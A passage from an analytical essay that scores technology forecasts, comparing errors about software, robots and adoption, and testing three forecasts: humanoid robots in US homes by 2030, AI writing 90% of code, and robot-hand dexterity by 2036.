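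His strict judging does not always favour him. He predicted that by 2025 people would be using conversational programs that kept track of long-term context, and he marks himself as too optimistic because language models still lack a proper memory of events. But ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's earlier conversations since 2025, so a more lenient judge might have counted the prediction as correct.

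The forecast that looks strangest today is that by 2020 the popular press would start to run stories saying that the era of deep learning was over. Taken literally, as a forecast about journalists, it did fairly well. In January 2019 MIT Technology Review analysed thousands of research papers and suggested that the era was coming to an end, although that magazine is hardly the popular press. As advice about the technology, the forecast would have been badly misleading, because deep learning produced ChatGPT less than two years after the deadline. The table omits this forecast and eight others with early dates for which the 2026 reviews give no verdict in words.

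Brooks also chose which subjects to predict. He nearly forecast when Bitcoin, then worth about $13,000, would fall to $200, but decided he knew too little about it. This was wise, though it means his record covers only subjects on which he felt confident. Nearly all of them involve physical machines, so his record is weak evidence of how well he judges software.

### Software, machines and adoption

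Recent forecasts seem to err in different directions depending on their subject. The table sorts some of the clearest cases.

| What the forecast was about | Progress was slower than forecast | Progress was faster than forecast |
|---|---|---|
| What software can do | The Dartmouth summer of 1956 | Olympiad gold; a Millennium Prize problem; the length of tasks AI can complete |
| What machines can do in the physical world | Executives' driverless cars; Brooks's robots for delivery and elderly care | Brooks's 2032 taxis |
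| How widely people use a technology | Electric cars in the US; carbon capture | Generative AI |

For software, the direction of the error has changed over time. Early AI researchers expected too much, while forecasters since 2022 have mostly expected too little. In between, there was no clear bias. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. The analysis found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected progress too soon. Anyone who responded by moving every software forecast later would have done so just before progress began to outpace the forecasts. Moving every forecast earlier now could lead to the opposite error.

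The contrast between software and machines might also come from who makes the forecasts. Many of the failed predictions about cars and robots came from people selling them, while outside experts made most of the overcautious ones about AI. The 2022 tournament helps separate these explanations, because the superforecasters answered questions on both subjects and had nothing to sell. They were too cautious about AI benchmarks and too hopeful about hydrogen and carbon capture. Brooks was also too hopeful about robots for the elderly, though he usually criticizes such hopes. The difference between software and machines is therefore probably real, although two questions are very few and hydrogen plants are an imperfect substitute for robots.

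It makes sense that forecasts err differently for software and hardware, because programs are easier to copy and test than machines. Someone checking a forecast about a household robot should therefore ask which part of the job is software. The robot may learn to plan a meal sooner than experts expect, but learn to clear the table later than its maker promises.

Forecasts of adoption are not consistently too high or too low, because adoption depends heavily on prices and laws. In 2024 fully electric cars made up 89% of new car sales in Norway, largely because of taxes on petrol cars, but less than 9% in the United States. Buyers in both countries could choose from much the same cars, so a forecaster who understood batteries perfectly would still have had to predict what each government would tax.

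## Three forecasts put to the test

A forecaster's record takes years to build, but readers usually have to judge a forecast when it appears. Each error described so far suggests a question they can ask right away.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| What would show that the forecast was wrong? | An event, place, date, quantity and named source |
| Who can use the machine today without an invitation from its maker? | Hours of paid use, and a log of every attempt |
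| What else can a person who does this task do, and can the machine do it too? | Tests on tasks and in places it has not practised |
| What drives the trend, and what would stop it? | A named cause, and a measure of the quantity that matters |
| Who will fit the machine into existing work, and who will pay? | Installation quotes and a payback time |
| How much human help does it still need? | Hours of help per hour of operation |
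| Who or what notices a mistake, and how much harm can it do first? | Automatic checks, or accident records |
| What has to wear out or change before it can spread? | The age of existing equipment, and what users would do without the machine for a month |
| How often have similar forecasts come true? | A scored list that includes the failures |

One missing condition can make a forecast fail even if it does well on everything else, so counting the unfavourable answers is a poor way to use the table. The questions also apply to forecasts that something will not happen. The reader then asks what prevents the machine from doing it and whether anyone is removing that obstacle.

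### Humanoids in a tenth of US homes by 2030

In his January 2026 scorecard, Brooks cites an unnamed chief executive of a humanoid company who says "they will be in 10% of US households by 2030". The wording is Brooks's summary. The forecast includes a number (equivalent to about 13 million homes), a place and a date, which is more than most forecasts do, but "by 2030" could mean by the start or the end of that year.

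How fast shipments would have to grow depends on how many humanoids makers ship now, and the counts disagree. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives 19,100 from one research firm, more than 22,000 from Counterpoint Research, and more than 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese makers. The consultancy Frost & Sullivan counted 36,000. According to EconoTimes' *Musk Sees 100 Million Humanoid Robots by 2031* (2026), that total includes small, wheeled and pre-programmed models, and only 6,000 were full-size humanoids with what the firm calls embodied intelligence.

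Counterpoint's figures are the most useful because they run to the end of September. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* puts Counterpoint's total for the first nine months at more than 38,000, including 16,000 in the third quarter. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, makers will ship about 54,000 humanoids in 2026. If it exceeds the third by 45%, as the third exceeded the average of the first two, they will ship about 61,000. A figure of 55,000 is therefore reasonable, and perhaps slightly low.

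Few of these robots do housework. *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* (杨, 2026) gives Counterpoint's breakdown by use for the first half of the year. More than 60% of the robots went to entertainment, education, research and the collection of training data. About 19% guided visitors or served in shops, 13% worked in manufacturing and 5% in logistics. That leaves at most 3% for everything else, including homes, although some of the entertainment robots may belong to families.

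If makers ship *N* robots in 2026 and multiply their shipments by *g* in each of the next *n* years, they reach the target when

> *N* × (*g* + *g*² + … + *g*ⁿ) = 13,000,000

The table assumes that every robot shipped from 2027 onwards goes to a different US home and keeps working.

| Starting point for 2026 | Yearly growth needed if the deadline is the end of 2030 | If it is the start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
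| 55,000 (all humanoids) | 3.6-fold | 5.8-fold |
| 15,000 (full-size ones, if their share stays the same as in Frost & Sullivan's smaller category and Counterpoint's total) | 5.1-fold | 9.2-fold |
| 1,650 (3% of the total, as an upper limit for homes) | About 9-fold | About 20-fold |

The target in the first row looks surprisingly achievable. By Counterpoint's count, shipments in the first half of 2026 were almost four times as high as a year earlier. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that another research firm, IDC, found they were 5.3 times as high. The industry could meet the later deadline if it kept growing at slightly below its recent rate.

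Brooks's objection that no technology has "ever come close to scaling at that rate" is too strong. The Pew Research Center found that 10% of American adults owned a tablet computer in December 2011, 20 months after Apple began selling the iPad. But the first iPad cost $499 and worked out of the box.

Growing almost fourfold is also much easier from a small base than from a large one. Even on the slower schedule, makers would have to ship 9.4 million robots to American homes in 2030 alone. Bank of America expects shipments of 1.2 million worldwide that year, according to Fortune (2026). JPMorgan expects US production to reach 300,000 to 400,000 by then (Gunn, 2026, *US humanoid robot production could hit 400,000 units by 2030, JPMorgan says*). Both banks expect rapid growth, but their figures are far below what the forecast requires.

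The same schedule can be checked early, because it requires about 200,000 humanoids to reach US homes in 2027. The company 1X, which makes the home humanoid NEO, aims to reach a rate of more than 100,000 a year only by the end of 2027, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots*. Even if 1X kept to its plan, other makers would have to supply most of the 200,000.

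#### What matters more than the growth rate

The growth in shipments is weak evidence about robots' usefulness in homes, because a robot can dance at a shopping centre without being able to clear a table. A much better test is whether it can do housework in a home it has never seen.

Two headlines on 20 August 2026 gave opposite impressions of Wang Xingxing's view on that question. Wang runs Unitree, one of the two largest humanoid makers. *Unitree CEO Says Humanoid Robots Near ‘ChatGPT Moment’* (Jungco, 2026) reported that he thought the industry was close to robots that could enter an unfamiliar home, take a simple command and handle most tasks. *Unitree Founder Says Humanoid Robots May Take a Decade* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that he thought truly versatile humanoids could be five to ten years away if development was slow. The two statements are compatible, but five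 to ten years means 2031 to 2036, which is after the deadline. Unitree had just listed its shares in Shanghai, so Wang had reason to sound confident.

Current robots are far from passing his test. According to *MIT Technology Review Reports Humanoid Robot Hype Outpaces Lab Reality* (2026), the most advanced systems can do complex tasks they have seen before but are very likely to fail at anything outside their training data. In one early sign of progress, a model from the start-up Physical Intelligence came close to putting a sweet potato in an air fryer, although its training had not covered that job.

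For a while, human operators could do remotely what the software can't, but not in 13 million homes. If each robot worked for an hour a day under full remote control, the makers would need about 2.3 million full-time operators. If software did 80% of the work, they would still need about 450,000.

Price is another obstacle. According to ABI Research's *1X's Humanoid Home Robot, NEO, Set to Hit the Market Soon*, NEO costs $20,000 to buy or $499 a month by subscription. The monthly fee is the same as the full price of that first iPad. A household that pays a cleaner $25 an hour would break even on the subscription only if NEO replaced about 4.6 hours of cleaning a week.

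Mistakes in a home can also hurt someone. Industrial robots have a red button that cuts the power to their motors, but a two-legged robot that loses power may fall on the person who pressed the button. Brooks estimates that the danger grows roughly with the cube of a robot's weight. He thinks this is why many makers are now building lighter robots, which cannot carry much or support an elderly person.

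The forecast does well on two of the questions, because a humanoid should need few changes to the building and households don't have to wait for an older robot to wear out. But similar forecasts have a poor record. All 18 of the executives' driverless-car forecasts that had come due by the end of 2025 had failed. Nvidia's chief executive predicted in January that humanoids would match human ability in 2026, and with less than a month left they are still far from it. Sifted reports that a more cautious maker, the London company Humanoid, does not expect to sell to households until the 2030s.

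A probability above 1% for this forecast would be hard to defend, largely because of its date. Morgan Stanley forecasts the same 10% share, or about 15 million robots, by 2035, according to Richard van Hooijdonk's blog. Reaching that by the end of 2035 would require growth of about 70% a year, which is very fast but not absurd.

### AI writing 90% of the code

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a much more controversial forecast at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, on 10 March 2025. He expected AI to be "writing 90 percent of the code" in "three to six months", and said that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all" of it. He also said programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the main design decisions.

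The deadlines are clear, 10 September 2025 at the latest for the first part and March 2026 for the second. But Amodei did not say whose code he meant or how to measure the share, and the score depends on whose code is counted. The second part can hardly be wrong, because he said only that we "may" be in such a world after twelve months.

If he meant all new code, the first part almost certainly failed. In April 2025 Google's chief executive said that AI suggestions were involved in well over 30% of the company's new code, and Microsoft's chief executive gave a figure of 20% to 30% for some of its projects. Both companies build AI coding tools and encourage their staff to use them, so the rest of the world is very unlikely to have overtaken them and reached 90% within five months.

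The forecast was more accurate inside Anthropic. In October 2025 Amodei said that the 90% figure was already true there and at some companies it worked with. The following January, a company spokesperson put the figure at 70% to 90%, which suggests that Amodei's claim had been true of some teams but not of the whole company. By the second deadline, some engineers there said that AI wrote all of their code, but two months earlier "essentially all" would have been an exaggeration for the company as a whole. All of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells the tools.

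As of late 2026, nobody has a reliable figure for how much of the world's code AI writes. Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code. If a leading AI developer reports only "most", AI is not yet writing essentially all code everywhere. Amodei's forecast was badly early for the world as a whole, but for the companies that adopt AI fastest, it was right about the direction and wrong by months, not years.

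#### What a share of code measures

A high share of code can also mean less than it seems to. For AI to write a share *s* of the lines, it has to write

> *s* / (1 − *s*)

lines for every line that a person writes. That is nine lines for a share of 90% and 99 lines for a share of 99%. A company could therefore reach 90% without its programmers writing any less than before, if AI added nine times as much code on top. It could also reach 90% because its programmers had almost stopped typing. The percentage is the same in both cases, but the effect on their jobs is very different.

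The step from 90% to 99% is also larger than it looks. If people kept writing the same amount of code, AI would have to write 11 times as much at 99% as at 90%. So "essentially all" is a much stronger forecast than "90 percent", although Amodei put only six to nine months between them.

#### Where the questions would have misled a reader

A careful reader who used the table in March 2025 would probably have been too sceptical. The forecaster was selling the product, and technology executives had a poor record with dates. Brooks holds that software typically takes 20 years or more to scale up, which would have put widespread use of AI coding tools in the 2040s. In July 2025 METR published a trial in which AI slowed experienced developers down, and this must have looked like a refutation of the forecast.

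METR's result did not contradict Amodei's forecast, because Amodei predicted who would write the code and METR measured how long the work took. A developer can let AI write nearly everything and still lose time explaining the task and correcting the result. The 20-year rule was also the wrong comparison for the fastest adopters, though it may still hold for the economy as a whole.

The answers to other questions in the table correctly suggested rapid progress. Coding tools were already on sale and easy to install, and compilers and tests caught many of their mistakes. The forecast did not assume that companies could do without programmers, so the need for human help did not count against it. A reader who gave these answers more weight than the forecaster's motive would have expected this progress, but would still not have expected AI to write 90% of the world's code by September.

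It would have been a mistake to let a general suspicion of executives outweigh specific facts about the product. Unlike the driverless cars that executives had been wrong about, an AI model that suggests code was already on sale, and its failures could not kill people.

### Robot hands "pathetic" beyond 2036

The third forecast comes from Brooks, a sceptic, who wrote in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* in March 2025 that "Deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036." The word "pathetic" is vague, and "beyond 2036" contradicts his explanation in the same post that the predictions run to 1 January 2036 and do not cover what might happen afterwards. The earlier date is fairer to use because he repeats it in his January 2026 scorecard.

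The forecast also fits awkwardly with his 2018 prediction that dexterous robot hands would become generally available between 2030 and 2040. If a dexterous hand is one that isn't pathetic, both forecasts can be right only if such hands arrive between 2036 and 2040. He may have become more pessimistic, which would be reasonable after watching the field for seven more years, but he does not say so.

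He is more hopeful about robots in general. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* he expects plenty of humanoids within fifteen years, though not ones that look like today's. A factory owner would therefore be wrong to read "pathetic" as "useless".

#### The same questions for a pessimist

Brooks does name the obstacle, the lack of touch data in robots' training, and he says he is confident of this argument for at least the next ten years. But a company can change the data it collects much faster than that. According to Richard van Hooijdonk's blog, Figure, one of the makers Brooks criticises, has already fitted its latest robot with touch sensors that can detect as little as three grams of pressure. The robot still has to learn to use the signals. Even so, companies have started to remove the obstacle, so it is weak support for a forecast that dexterity will stay poor for a decade.

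The question about mistakes also counts against his forecast. A robot hand that drops a spoon does no harm, and a camera or touch sensor can detect the drop. The hand can try again thousands of times, day and night. AI models learned to write code in a similar way, although a real hand is far slower than a program and wears out.

He was right in 19 of the 20 settled cases in which he said that something would not happen before a certain date. Laplace's rule gives the next such forecast a 91% chance of being right, which is probably too high for this one. Most of those 20 forecasts had deadlines less than ten years away, so they had less time to go wrong. Dexterity also depends partly on software, where recent forecasts have tended to be too cautious.

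Slow deployment could also make him look right for the wrong reason. Suppose a company invents an excellent hand in 2033 but needs five years to build factories for it. Almost every robot at work on 1 January 2036 would still have poor hands, even though the technical problem had been solved. A fair test should therefore use the best hand a customer can buy, not the typical hand in use.

#### A measurable version

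Wang's test of a robot in an unfamiliar home is a better model than "pathetic", but it measures the whole robot and does not list the tasks. A test of hands alone could build on the idea of finding objects in a bag by touch:

> No robot hand on sale to US businesses on 1 January 2036 will be able to pass the following test. The hand must find named household objects by touch and remove them from ten opaque bags, each holding 20 objects. To pass, it must remove at least 160 of the 200 objects and take at most three times as long as a typical adult needs. Nobody may control the hand remotely or tell its makers in advance which objects the bags contain. The forecast is void unless an independent laboratory runs the test during 2036 and publishes every attempt.

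A test with a single bag would be too easy to pass by luck. If failures were independent, a hand that finds each object 70% of the time would find at least 16 out of 20 in about a quarter of tests, but at least 160 out of 200 in only about one test in a thousand.

Brooks might set a different limit from three times an adult's time. A second version of the test could be easier, allowing ten times the adult's time for 100 objects. A hand that passed only the easier version would fit his remark that dexterity "may improve markedly" without matching people. Given his record and the slow, simple grip of today's humanoids, he will probably be right that no hand passes the harder version. But one may well pass the easier version within ten years.
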